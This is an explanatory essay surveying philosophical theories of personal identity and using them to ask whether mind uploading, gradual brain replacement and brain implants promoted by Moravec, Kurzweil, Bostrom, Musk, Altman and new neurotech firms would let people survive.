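# Personal identity and survival in proposals to merge humans with AI

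## What it means to survive, and the main theories of personal identity

Personal identity is the area of philosophy concerned with what people are and what makes a person at one time the same individual as a person at another. For centuries, people usually asked these questions for religious reasons, wanting to know whether whoever wakes in the next world would be the person who died in this one. Technology has become another reason to ask, because some engineers, futurists and philosophers propose that humans outlive their bodies, or keep pace with artificial intelligence, by moving their minds into computers or joining their brains to machines. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core eventually.

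Chalmers split the question "will I survive?" into whether the being at the end of the process would be conscious and whether that being would be you. Answering yes to the first doesn't settle the second, since a conscious machine with all your memories might still be someone new.

### Two meanings of "the same"

Identical twins can share a face, a build and perhaps a manner, so that even their friends confuse them. Exact likeness is called qualitative identity. The twins are still two people, since one can marry while the other stays single, and one can die while the other lives. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, and no amount of likeness is enough for it. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If the twin were killed, Chalmers would still be alive. If Chalmers were killed instead, he would be dead, and the twin's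 survival would be at best some consolation.

A person can also remain numerically the same while changing in quality. A girl of six and the woman of sixty she becomes differ in almost every quality, but they are numerically one person. When relatives complain that a stroke has made someone "a different person", they are describing a change in her qualities, and the complaint makes sense only if she is the same person who existed before the stroke. Survival, in the strict sense, means that someone who exists later is numerically identical to you.

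Identity also differs from the evidence for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out, a court may rightly convict on fingerprints, yet having your fingerprints is not what makes someone you. You could lose your fingers and survive, and a stranger could in principle have the same prints. Much of the dispute between the theories is about whether memories and a familiar character are also just evidence of identity or are what it consists in.

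Many arguments about uploading rely on the transitivity of numerical identity: if a = b and b = c, then a = c. If the child in the photograph is the woman who bought the house, and that woman is the pensioner who sold it, then the child is the pensioner. Likeness is not transitive. In a row of paint chips running from red to orange, each chip may be indistinguishable by eye from its neighbour, yet the two ends look very different. Because identity is transitive, anyone who claims that it consists in some relation, such as remembering, must choose a transitive relation. Transitivity also means that if two later people were both you, they would have to be the same person, and that if each of a hundred small changes preserves the person, all hundred together do too.

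### Four procedures

*Scan-and-copy uploading* means recording a brain's structure and running a model of it on a computer. In the destructive form that Chalmers describes, technicians freeze the brain and record, slice by slice, where the neurons are and how they connect. They then load the data into a program that simulates how neurons behave. A non-destructive scan would gather the same information and leave the original brain alive, but it would require imaging fine enough to trace neurons and synapses, the junctions between them, without cutting into the brain. Chalmers saw no prospect of such technology soon.

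*Gradual replacement* swaps a working brain's parts for artificial ones, a few at a time, until none of the original is left. In the version most often discussed, a tiny robot attaches to a neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and connections, and takes its place. The process then repeats with the next neuron until all have been replaced. The new parts may sit inside the skull, or a radio link may hand the processing to a computer elsewhere. The person could be awake throughout.

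*Augmentation* adds implants or external AI systems to a living brain that stays in place. An implant might read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both, and a connected AI system might do some of the remembering or planning.

*Reconstruction from records* builds a likeness of a person, who may have been dead for decades, from surviving evidence about them. Chalmers lists brain scans and other medical data, genetic material, audio and video, writings, and the testimony of people who knew them. He thinks a superintelligent AI might reconstruct a lot from these, because what we know about human brains in general limits what the missing parts could have been like.

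### How philosophers test a theory of identity

Philosophers disagree about which theory of personal identity is correct. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological theory, 17% a biological one and 12% a further-fact view. The rest were unsure, did not know the issue, thought there was no fact of the matter, or gave some other answer.

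The standard method for studying personal identity is to imagine cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, John Locke was arguably the first to devise such cases specifically for persons. The American philosopher W. V. Quine objected that the method assumes words have a logical force beyond what our past needs have given them. On his view, "same person" may have no application to bodies that swap minds. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher behind much of the modern debate, replied in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that these cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that the beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. This reply shows that we have the beliefs but not that they are true, and Parfit went on to argue that some of them are false.

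### Psychological continuity

The most popular theory starts from Locke's chapter *Of Identity and Diversity* (1694). Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. On this account, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the later one is conscious of the earlier one's thoughts and actions as her own. Locke distinguished the person from the "man", the human animal, which lasts as long as a single life keeps organising its changing matter.

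Locke distinguished the person from the animal by imagining that the soul of a prince, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Everyone sees, Locke wrote, that the result is the same person as the prince and accountable only for the prince's actions, though to everybody else he would still look like the same cobbler. This remains the best argument for the theory, because when a story separates someone's mind from their body, most people judge that the person goes with the mind.

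In *Locke's account of our personal identity* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid took Locke to mean that identity consists in memory, and argued that this view leads to a contradiction. In Reid's example, a boy is beaten at school for robbing an orchard. Years later, as a brave young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the beating. He later becomes a general who remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the beating. By the memory test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy. Since identity is transitive, the general must also be the same person as the boy. But remembering is not transitive, and the general doesn't remember the beating, so by the memory test he is not the same person as the boy.

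The English bishop Joseph Butler raised an earlier objection in *Of personal Identity* (1736). He argued that consciousness of being the same person presupposes that you are the same person, so it cannot create that fact, just as knowledge cannot create the truth it is knowledge of. For example, you actually remember a wedding, rather than only seeming to, only if you were there, so using memory to define who was there is circular. Dreamless sleep is also a problem because nobody remembers it, so by a strict memory test, the person sleeping dreamlessly in your bed last night was not you.

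Parfit and the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker revised the memory theory to answer these objections. To avoid the circularity, Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience need not have been your own. To account for sleep, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he replaced memory with the broader idea of causal dependence between mental states. You hold most of your beliefs this morning because you held them last night while unconscious. Answering Reid's example of the general requires distinguishing two relations.

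*Psychological connectedness* consists of direct psychological links between a person at two times. Parfit (1973) gave as examples the links between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the later action, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, since there can be more or fewer links. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called two stages of a life *strongly* connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as hold from each day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can hold between two times that have no direct connection.

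Some invented figures show how far connectedness and continuity can diverge. Suppose that each day you lose 1% of your remaining connections to a given past day. Within about ten weeks fewer than half are left, so you are no longer strongly connected to that day, and after ten years almost none remain. But every day in the decade is strongly connected to the next, so continuity across the ten years is complete. The general is continuous with the boy in this way. Continuity is also transitive, unlike memory, because two chains joined end to end make a longer chain. The threshold of one half is a stipulation, and nobody knows how to count these connections.

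In its repaired form, the theory is that a later being is you if it is psychologically continuous with you and the continuity has the right kind of cause. The main difficulty is branching, in which two or more later people are continuous with one earlier person, who cannot be identical to all of them. Most defenders respond by adding the condition that nobody else is continuous with you at the same time.

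Psychological theorists also disagree about what counts as the "right kind of cause". Shoemaker held that a person could change bodies if a machine read all the mental contents of their brain and wrote them into another brain, wiping what was there. Peter Unger, who also defends a psychological theory, disagreed. The most permissive position is the *pattern view*, or patternism, on which a person is, or persists as, a pattern of information or organisation that different materials could carry. This is the psychological theory in computational form. The mind relates to the brain as a program relates to the machine running it, and for a person to survive, the program must continue. Eric Olson (2003) writes in *An Argument for Animalism* that every philosophy teacher has heard some version of this view, often with the question of how else anyone could survive a Star Trek transporter. Olson adds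 that if you literally are such a pattern, you are not a concrete object, and there could be several of you, as there are many running copies of one web browser. Psychological theorists who take a person to be a particular thinking thing need not accept that people are patterns, and whether a person could be one is a further question.

### Animalism

Animalism is the view that each of us is a biological organism and lasts exactly as long as that organism does. As Olson (2015) insists in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, "we are animals" is an answer to the question of what we are. Locke's followers are answering a different question, which is what it takes for us to persist. Animalists answer that second question by adding the claim that animals persist by staying alive, whatever happens to their mental lives. A human animal begins as an embryo with no mind and may end in a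 vegetative state without one.

Olson's main argument has three premises, each of which looks hardly worth stating:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being sitting in your chair.

It follows that you are that animal. The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject a premise, and each rejection has consequences that are hard to accept. Rejecting the first means holding that there are no human animals, and presumably no organisms of any kind. Rejecting the second means holding that a creature with a healthy, educated human brain cannot use it to think, in which case dogs presumably cannot think either. Rejecting the third means accepting that there are two thinkers in the chair, you and an animal with exactly your thoughts. It is then hard to see how you could know which one you are, because the animal has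 the same reasons as you to believe, wrongly in its case, that it is not an animal.

Defenders of psychological theories have answers. Shoemaker argued that animals cannot think, because the causal roles that define mental states require a bearer that goes where its mind goes, and an animal does not. Harold Noonan proposed that the word "I" refers only to beings that persist psychologically, so when the animal in the chair says "I", the word refers to you and nobody is mistaken. *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2017) also describes a constitution view, on which a human animal makes up a person without being that person, much as a lump of bronze makes up a statue. These positions are coherent, but they look ad hoc, and it is hard to imagine anyone adopting them who did not already want to reject animalism.

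People want to reject animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal, because of a thought experiment about brain transplants. Surgeons move your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain responsible for most thinking, into the empty skull of a second body. The patient who wakes up has your memories and plans, and most people judge that this patient is you with a new body. But the surgeons only moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant. The original animal is still where it was, without its cerebrum, and perhaps still breathing if the surgeons left the lower brain alone. If you went to the new body and the animal stayed, you were never that animal, because, as Olson puts it, a thing can't leave itself behind.

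Olson accepts that you would stay on the table and somebody else would wake up convinced of being you. He thinks we naturally believe otherwise because, in real life, anyone mentally continuous with you is always the same animal as you. Mental continuity is therefore excellent evidence of identity, and in his view we mistake it for identity itself. Paul Snowdon tried to weaken the intuition with another case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A tumour will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a healthy donated one, but you would lose all your memories, plans and preferences. If it is not obvious that you could not survive this operation, then it is not obvious that people go where their brains go.

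Snowdon's case weakens the intuition a little, though many readers will still have it. Animalism fits our judgements about real life better than our judgements about imagined surgery. For example, most people looking at an ultrasound of a twelve-week foetus believe they are seeing someone who will be born and grow up, though no adult is mentally continuous with a foetus of that age.

### The brain view

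On the brain view, a person survives as long as enough of the brain that supports the mind keeps working. The best argument for this view is the brain transplant case. If you would go with your brain, the simplest explanation is that its continued working keeps you in existence. This does not imply that you could survive as copied information, since only living tissue was moved. The view also fits ordinary medicine. People survive amputations and heart transplants, and surgeons sometimes remove an entire cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy without anyone concluding that the patient has ceased to exist.

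Some philosophers hold that we literally are brains, or parts of brains, which has the odd implication that you weigh about three pounds and have never seen yourself in a mirror. Others hold that a person is larger than a brain but cannot outlast it.

A defender of either version has to explain why the brain matters. If it matters because it carries memory and character, then anything else that carried them equally well should do, and the view becomes a form of the psychological theory. If it matters as living tissue, the rest of the organism is living tissue too, and the view moves closer to animalism. A defender can avoid both results by claiming that only the brain, working without interruption, can keep a particular stream of consciousness going, but nobody can currently check that claim.

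"Enough of the brain" is also vague. If one hemisphere is enough, and a person's two hemispheres were working in different skulls, there would be two candidates for being that person. The brain view therefore has the same branching problem as the psychological theory.

### The closest-continuer theory

The American philosopher Robert Nozick addressed such competitions in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his theory, you are whichever later candidate continues you most closely, provided that it is close enough and has no equal rival. He used the example of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers that broke up in the 1930s. Imagine that a few members reach Istanbul and keep meeting there, believing the rest to be dead. They can reasonably say that they are the Vienna Circle. After the war they learn that a larger group had gone on meeting in America. Now it seems that the Circle had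 moved to America and the Istanbul meetings were an offshoot, although the members in Istanbul were not mistaken about anything that happened at their own meetings.

Nozick thought that personal identity works the same way. The theory matches how we already talk about clubs, ships and firms, and it never produces a contradiction, because at most one candidate can count as the original. It can also give weight to both body and mind, so nobody has to decide in advance that only one counts.

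The objection to the closest-continuer theory is that your survival would depend on what happens to somebody else. Whether a patient who wakes up after an operation is you would depend on whether a better or equally good candidate is waking up in the next room, and the patient might never find out. Chalmers notes that some people will find this makes survival an "unacceptably extrinsic matter". This kind of dependence is acceptable for clubs, because it matters little which group is really the Circle, but it is much harder to believe about whether someone is alive. Psychological theorists who add the clause forbidding rivals face the same objection and have no better answer to it. Closest-continuer theorists must also say how to measure closeness, and two people who weigh body and memory differently can accept the theory and still disagree about who survived.

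### The further-fact view

Psychological theorists, animalists, defenders of the brain view and Nozick all explain identity in terms of something else, such as memory, life, brain tissue or how closely a later person continues an earlier one. Defenders of the further-fact view reject all such explanations and hold that identity is something beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as the presence of the same soul.

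Butler thought that trying to define personal identity, like trying to define equality, would only confuse us. We grasp our identity by comparing ourselves now with ourselves twenty years ago, just as we grasp equality by comparing twice two with four. A man may swear that the same tree has stood in a field for fifty years, though perhaps none of its original particles remain. The tree is the same in a "loose and popular" sense, which is good enough for settling who owns it. Butler held that persons are the same in the strict sense, which does not allow for a change of substance. Reid agreed, and took the self to be an immaterial substance without parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*. He thought that memory gives you knowledge of your past but does not make that past yours.

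Richard Swinburne is the best-known modern defender of the view that personal identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. He holds that a human being is a compound of an immaterial soul and a body, and that a person goes where the soul goes. He argued that if a brain were divided between two bodies, an observer could know where every atom and every memory had ended up and still not know which of the two resulting people, if either, was the original. He concluded that identity must be a fact beyond these. The view does not require belief in souls, and Trenton Merricks holds a version on which the continuities are evidence of identity but there is no informative account of what identity consists in.

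Parfit (1982) rejects the view that personal identity involves a further fact beyond physical and psychological connections, but may give the clearest statement of its appeal. Most of us are inclined to believe that the question "will that person be me?" must always have an answer, and that the answer must be all or nothing. Physical and psychological connections can hold to any degree, so this belief could be true only if identity does not consist only in them. Parfit concluded that the belief is false. Someone who finds it impossible to give up has a reason to accept a further fact.

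The trouble with basing identity on a soul is that nobody could detect one. Locke argued that if you had the soul of Nestor, who fought at Troy, but no consciousness of anything Nestor did, you would be no more Nestor than if some particles of his body had become part of yours. And if souls changed places every night but left all memories and habits where they were, nobody would notice. Butler and Reid would appeal to the certainty each of us has of being the same self as yesterday, but a newly arrived soul with the old memories would be just as certain.

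Whether consciousness is a further fact beyond the physical ones is a separate question from whether personal identity is a further fact. Chalmers thinks consciousness is such a fact, but he has more sympathy for a psychological theory of identity than for a biological one.

### The no-self view

Unlike the positions so far, the no-self view denies that there is a person whose survival is at issue. It holds that thoughts and experiences occur but nobody has them. Olson finds the view in Indian Buddhism and names David Hume and Bertrand Russell among the Western philosophers who denied or at least doubted their own existence. Hume is also the source of a milder position, the bundle view, on which each of us is "a bundle or collection of different perceptions". On this view you do exist, and you are made of thoughts.

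The classic argument against the self comes from a Buddhist dialogue, *The Questions of King Milinda*. The monk Nagasena asks the king whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels, the frame, or something apart from all of these. The king has to say no each time. The monk argues that "Nagasena", like "chariot", is a handy name for parts in a certain arrangement. In modern terms, a list of every organ, every thought and every causal link between them would already explain everything a person does, so adding a self to the list would explain nothing more.

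Butler considered a related idea, that a new self replaces the old one from moment to moment, and thought that stating it plainly was nearly enough to refute it. If today's self and tomorrow's are different, today's has no more stake in what happens to tomorrow's than in what happens to a stranger, and no sane person looks after their health on that basis. This is hard to dispute as a point about human psychology, but it is weaker as an argument, because a belief can be very hard to shake off and still be false. There is also the logical worry, which Olson raises, that if the existence of persons is an illusion, there is no one to be deluded by it.

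On the no-self view, nobody strictly survives anything, even a night's sleep. A defender of this view who still sees a reason to plan for tomorrow must find it in the looser links between one day's thoughts and the next. This brings the view close to that of Parfit, who accepted that persons exist but denied that their identity is what matters.

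## How to find the theory of identity behind a proposal

People who offer survival through technology seldom name a theory of personal identity, but they rely on one all the same, because whether you will "live on" in a computer depends on what you are. Four questions are usually enough to find the theory:

1. What does the procedure keep?
2. What can it lose?
3. Who gets the benefit, the present person or a successor?
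4. Which theory of identity would make the promise true?

In *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), the philosopher Sebastian Gäb imagines a salesman who offers, for a small fee, to scan a dying patient's brain and store all its information on a cloud server. The procedure preserves this information but not the brain or the rest of the body. The salesman promises that the patient, not a replacement, will benefit, because "You're not your body – you are your mind." This promise is true only if a person can survive as information, which requires the pattern view or something close to it. If animalism or the brain view is correct, the patient will die and the upload will be someone else with the patient's memories.

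The salesman states his theory, which makes it easy to identify. When nobody states one, the best clue is what the procedure can discard, since on most theories there is something you cannot survive losing. If a procedure discards the brain, a promoter who says you survive it cannot consistently accept either animalism or the brain view. On the closest-continuer theory, survival also depends on whether the procedure leaves a rival candidate for being you. On the further-fact view, even a complete list of what the procedure keeps might not settle whether you survived.

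Asking who benefits helps clarify whether "we" means particular people or a group whose members can change. "We will live on in our machines" could come true even if everyone now alive dies, just as a family can outlast all its present members. The philosopher Susan Schneider points out in the magazine article *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) that people who think the self is an illusion might still want to enhance themselves, because they value superintelligence and would like their successor to have it. That aim is coherent, but it isn't survival and doesn't require a theory of identity.

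A promoter may never have thought about the theory of identity that would make their promise true. Schneider, for instance, doubts that Elon Musk has considered the classic positions. A reader needs to know the minimum that would have to be true for the promise to hold.

### Moravec: the pattern and the jelly

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), gave unusually direct answers. He wanted mind transfer because he was sure that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every area and exclude them from everything interesting. He expected some readers to object that a copy of a person is somebody new, a deluded impostor whose adventures are no comfort to the dead original. Moravec said this objection assumes *body identity*, the idea that the stuff of a human body defines the person. He argued instead for *pattern identity*, the idea that the essence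 of a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery supports them. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." He drew the same contrast in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *Pattern Identity*, a critical essay on uploading, calls the book's version the most complete case for the view in print.

Moravec also made clear that people alive now were supposed to benefit. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he asks whether "you and I, personally" can share in the world of intelligent machines without losing our identity. He considers transplanting a living brain into a robot body but rejects the idea because it would leave people with their biggest handicap, the brain's fixed intelligence.

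Moravec's solution is an operation on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models them. The patient holds a button that switches between the tissue and the simulation. Once the patient is satisfied that the two don't differ, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end the skull is empty, and the program runs a new body. The patient has lost everything biological but kept the pattern, so if pattern identity is true, Moravec can deliver what he promised.

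Moravec's 1986 essay offers readers who dislike surgery other routes, which don't all preserve the same thing. The simplest is to scan the brain in one go. Another uses a portable computer, perhaps in the form of eyeglasses, that watches and listens to you through the prime of your life until it can fool your friends on the phone. When you die, it moves into a mechanical body and takes over your responsibilities. This mimic preserves your outward behaviour, but Moravec defines a person by the process going on inside. To count the mimic as you, he would need to add to pattern identity the claim that a machine that imitates you well enough must be running the same process.

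In another version, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres, and connect the cut ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes messages between the hemispheres. It then learns from these messages and adds its own, and as the brain loses functions with age, the computer takes them over. The proposal starts as an implant and ends as an upload. You would survive the first years under nearly any theory of identity, but you would survive to the end only under a psychological theory that accepts artificial parts.

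Moravec also applies his view to copies, comparing a person to a sentence that is still one message when printed in thousands of books. On this view, nobody dies if a machine produces two of you and somebody immediately destroys one, but destroying either after they have lived separate lives for a year is murder. He says a recent backup tape would save "most of you" from a fatal accident. Numerical identity doesn't come in degrees, so "most of you" has to refer to something looser, such as likeness or psychological connectedness.

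The looser notion matters more the further ahead Moravec looks. He expects uploaded people to trade memories and skills until each remembers mostly other people's experiences, and he predicts that "concepts of life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning". The article makes its promise to "you and I, personally", but by the end it is no longer clear that any particular person would be there to benefit.

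### Kurzweil: the stream and the double

Schneider classes the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as a patternist, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The main evidence is a comparison in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil argues that the particles in a body are always changing, and that even long-lived cells such as neurons renew their molecules within a month. He therefore compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson quotes Kurzweil's tentative conclusion that "I am a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time".

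Comparing a person to a ripple in a stream shows only that you can lose your present particles a few at a time. Animalists and defenders of the brain view also accept this, since living tissue exchanges matter constantly. Uploading requires a pattern that can leave the living body altogether. If engineers laid out the same rocks in another river, they would get a very similar ripple, and most people would call it a second ripple.

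Kurzweil saw a version of this problem himself. In *Who am I + What am I* (2023), most of which repeats an argument he had published in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he imagines that someone scans him in his sleep and builds a copy, "Ray 2". In the morning he hears the good news that he now exists in a more durable form and that nobody needs his old body any more. Kurzweil says that he might "beg to differ". His argument then runs as follows:

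1. Ray 2 has all my memories, but I may not even know that he exists, so he is not me.
2. If someone makes the copy and then destroys the original, that is therefore the end of me.
3. Gradual replacement finishes in the same state, with a new version and no old one, so it is the end of me too.
4. But my body is already replacing its parts all the time. Am I constantly giving way to somebody else?

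He doesn't answer the last question, and goes back to asking who he is. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, Kurzweil writes that people go through gradual replacement naturally and assume that their identity persists. The same facts about turnover cast doubt on the belief that we last from month to month in the earlier piece, whereas here that belief makes replacement look safe.

"Patternist" therefore only partly fits Kurzweil. If sharing his pattern were enough to be him, Ray 2 would be him, and he denies that. Anyone who cites Kurzweil in support of uploading needs to specify the procedure, because his discussion of Ray 2 is an argument against scan-and-copy uploading. Whether gradual replacement avoids this objection depends on the third step, where he assumes that two processes with the same result must have the same effect on who survives.

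### Bostrom's parenthesis and Olson's three presuppositions

Bostrom was more guarded. In 2001 he wrote that if we could scan the connections of a human brain and simulate them on a computer, we could "migrate from our biological embodiments to a purely digital substrate", adding in brackets "given certain philosophical assumptions about the nature of consciousness and personal identity". The *Transhumanist FAQ*, which he wrote with others, describes a future in which people "live as information patterns on vast super-fast computer networks". Someone who migrates is the same person on arrival, so Bostrom was promising the benefit to present people. The words in brackets make that promise conditional on assumptions they don't specify.

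Olson spelled them out. Transhumanism is a movement that aims to improve and lengthen human life through technology, and he calls the claim that technology could literally move a person from a human organism into a computer its "central dogma". The claim has three presuppositions:

1. A computer could support a conscious person, with the kind of mental life that you and I have.
2. One of us could become that person.
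3. Technology can advance far enough for someone to do it.

Even if computers could be conscious, it would not follow that a human being could get into one. Olson points out that there might be gods even if none of us could become a god. He also compares uploading with the resurrection of the dead. The existence of a next world full of people psychologically like us would not explain how anyone gets there from the grave, just as the existence of conscious computers would not explain how anyone gets into one. And even if uploading is possible, nobody may ever manage it. Olson doubts that engineers could ever make a perfect physical duplicate of a human being, though God could, and he sees no reason to be hopeful about uploading either.

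These distinctions are useful for reading news about AI. If researchers proved that a machine was conscious, they would establish the first presupposition but not the second, that a person can move from a brain to a computer. Olson complains that transhumanists argue at length for conscious computers and then take this move for granted. The complaint is unfair to Moravec, who argued explicitly for pattern identity, and to Chalmers, who treats identity as a separate problem, but it fits Bostrom's bracketed aside fairly well.

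Olson also argues from the second presupposition that if people can move into computers, no computer is itself a person. If the right program could turn the machine into a conscious being, uploading you would leave two thinkers in one place, you and the machine, and neither could tell which it was, as with the person and the animal in one chair. Olson finds this absurd and concludes that believers in uploading have to say that a computer merely houses a person. They then have to explain what the housed thing is. Many call it a pattern, an answer that Olson rejects.

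Gäb divides the requirements differently. He thinks uploading needs both a psychological account of personal identity and a computational theory of the mind, on which mental states are patterns of information processing. "Roses are red" carries the same information in ink, speech or Morse code, and a mind could supposedly run on neurons or chips in the same way. Someone could therefore reject uploading without becoming an animalist, by agreeing that a person goes wherever their psychology goes but holding that only a living brain can carry it.

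A few promoters name their theory. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which investigates whether preserving brains after death could work, endorses what it calls the patternism hypothesis. In *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation*, it offers cochlear and retinal implants as evidence. The foundation argues that when such a device joins the nervous system of a deaf or blind person, a very small part of that person's self already runs as a technological pattern. But animalists and defenders of the brain view also expect these patients to survive. Only evidence from a patient who had lost the brain could favour patternism over these rivals.

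### Proposals that leave the brain in place

Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. A year later he argued that people would have to connect their brains to technology to avoid "being left behind and being effectively useless, or like a pet", as Forlini recounts in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (2026). About 26 people, all with severe disabilities, now use the company's device, which picks up signals from neurons through 64 fine wires and sends them to a phone or tablet. The implant is designed to keep the whole brain and serve the person who has it. Musk promises here that people will stay useful, and that promise is compatible with any theory of identity on which a person survives brain surgery.

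Musk has made a much bigger promise about the same technology. In 2022 the media executive Mathias Döpfner asked him whether people might one day download their brain capacity into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and suggested that this would be a kind of eternal life. Musk agreed, according to Techaeris' *Elon Musk thinks you might like to upload your brain* (2022). He said that no longer being in your own body would "definitely" make a difference, but he thought the process could preserve memories and personality.

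At Tesla's 2025 shareholder meeting, Musk connected this idea to Neuralink. He said the implant might take "an approximate snapshot of somebody's mind", which engineers could then upload to an Optimus body (eWeek, *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years*). He conceded that the copy would not be identical to the original but would probably be "pretty close" (dev.ua, *In less than 20 years we will be able to upload*).

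The closeness of the copy bears only on qualitative identity. For the robot to give you eternal life, it would have to be you, which requires a pattern view that counts an approximate pattern as the same one. The view must also account for the original, who could still be alive alongside the robot, since an implant can record a snapshot without anyone dying. Musk did not name a theory of identity on either occasion.

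Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to interpret because he doesn't commit to a procedure. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. He said the merge might involve electrodes in the brain or just close friendships with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media. A friendship with a chatbot presumably threatens your identity no more than a friendship with a neighbour, but electrodes could change you slightly or almost completely.

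It is also unclear whom Altman means by "we". Sometimes he means people alive now, and elsewhere he means the species, as when he writes that we will design our own descendants, or that we may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A species can survive a transition that none of its living members survive. Altman never promises in the essay that any particular person will survive, so he doesn't need a theory of identity. Readers who find a promise of immortality there have added it themselves. His later remarks don't change this. He wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", a line that appears in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, and The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting tools that "augment and elevate people" instead of replacing them.

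Merge Labs, a laboratory set up to pursue Altman's idea, launched in January 2026. Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity, and OpenAI took part in the first funding round, which raised $252 million according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the lab's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The founders hope to read activity across much of the brain with ultrasound, helped by proteins that would make the neurons' signals easier to detect. Their device might first sit on the membrane around the brain and one day outside the head. The plan adds something to neurons without removing any, and the user gets the benefit, which the co-founder Alex Blania describes as a wider experience of the world.

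Another co-founder, Sumner Norman, told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum" and that technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. The continuum can extend further than he described, since a device that supplies new functions might later take over some that the brain still performs. Somebody would then have to decide whether the idle brain tissue matters.

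Kurzweil became an adviser in September 2026 to Subsense, a company that wants to reach the brain without surgery. According to Oreskovic in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026), its method is to send charged nanoparticles in through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. The work is still preclinical and includes some experiments on mice. Kurzweil said at the announcement that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. In its press release, Subsense (2026) cited his 2014 forecast that nanotechnology could "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". The neocortex is the brain's outer layer, which does much of our thinking.

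In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil describes merging with AI as "expanding who we are". Something that expands changes in quality but remains the same thing, so the phrase presupposes that the person still exists afterwards. Fortune printed the phrase beside Schneider's warning that, after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you". Kurzweil had the same worry when he wrote about Ray 2, but he does not return to it in his public remarks on joining Subsense.

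### Who states a theory and who does not

Writers on uploading say more about identity than people who promote implants. Moravec and the Brain Preservation Foundation name their theory, Bostrom warns that he needs one, and Kurzweil publishes a puzzle that his own argument leads him into. Altman's essay, OpenAI's statement, the Merge Labs founders' launch interview and the Subsense release contain no theory of identity and no account of what would happen if a device made parts of the brain redundant. Musk is an exception, because he promises uploads without a theory. The sample is small, and nobody would expect a funding announcement to discuss metaphysics, so part of the difference probably comes from comparing people who write books with people who run companies.

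Proposals for the devices that companies are building now can reasonably leave out a theory of identity, because almost every theory gives the same answer while the brain stays in place and keeps working. Choosing a theory may become necessary because of the reasons people give for merging. Musk wants humans to keep up with AI, which keeps improving while neurons stay much as they are. Moravec concluded in the 1980s that keeping up would eventually mean leaving the brain behind, and Chalmers expects the same in the long run. If they are right, an implant that starts as an addition will have to do a growing share of the thinking. They could be wrong, because people might be content with a fast assistant outside the skull, and then no part of the brain would need replacing.

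The safest approach is to ask the four questions about each stage of a proposal separately, and to ask them again whenever a stage removes something. In the table, "any theory" means any theory on which people survive ordinary medical treatment, so it excludes the no-self view.

| Proposal | What it keeps | What it gives up | Theory that the promise needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: replacing an awake patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer | The pattern and process, without a break | The whole brain and body | The pattern view, or another psychological theory that accepts artificial parts |
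| Moravec: scanning the brain in one go | The pattern | The whole brain and body | The pattern view |
| Moravec: a computer that learns to imitate you | Outward behaviour and some details of your life | The brain and body, and perhaps the process inside | A pattern view on which a good enough imitation is the same pattern |
| Moravec: a computer joined to both hemispheres | At first the brain, later only the pattern | At first the link between the hemispheres, later the whole brain | Any theory at first, later a psychological theory that accepts artificial parts |
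| Kurzweil: the copy "Ray 2" | The pattern, in a second body | Nothing, unless someone destroys the original | None, since Kurzweil denies that the copy is him |
| Bostrom: simulating a scanned brain | The structure of the brain's connections | The biological body | A psychological theory that allows transfer as information, and conscious computers |
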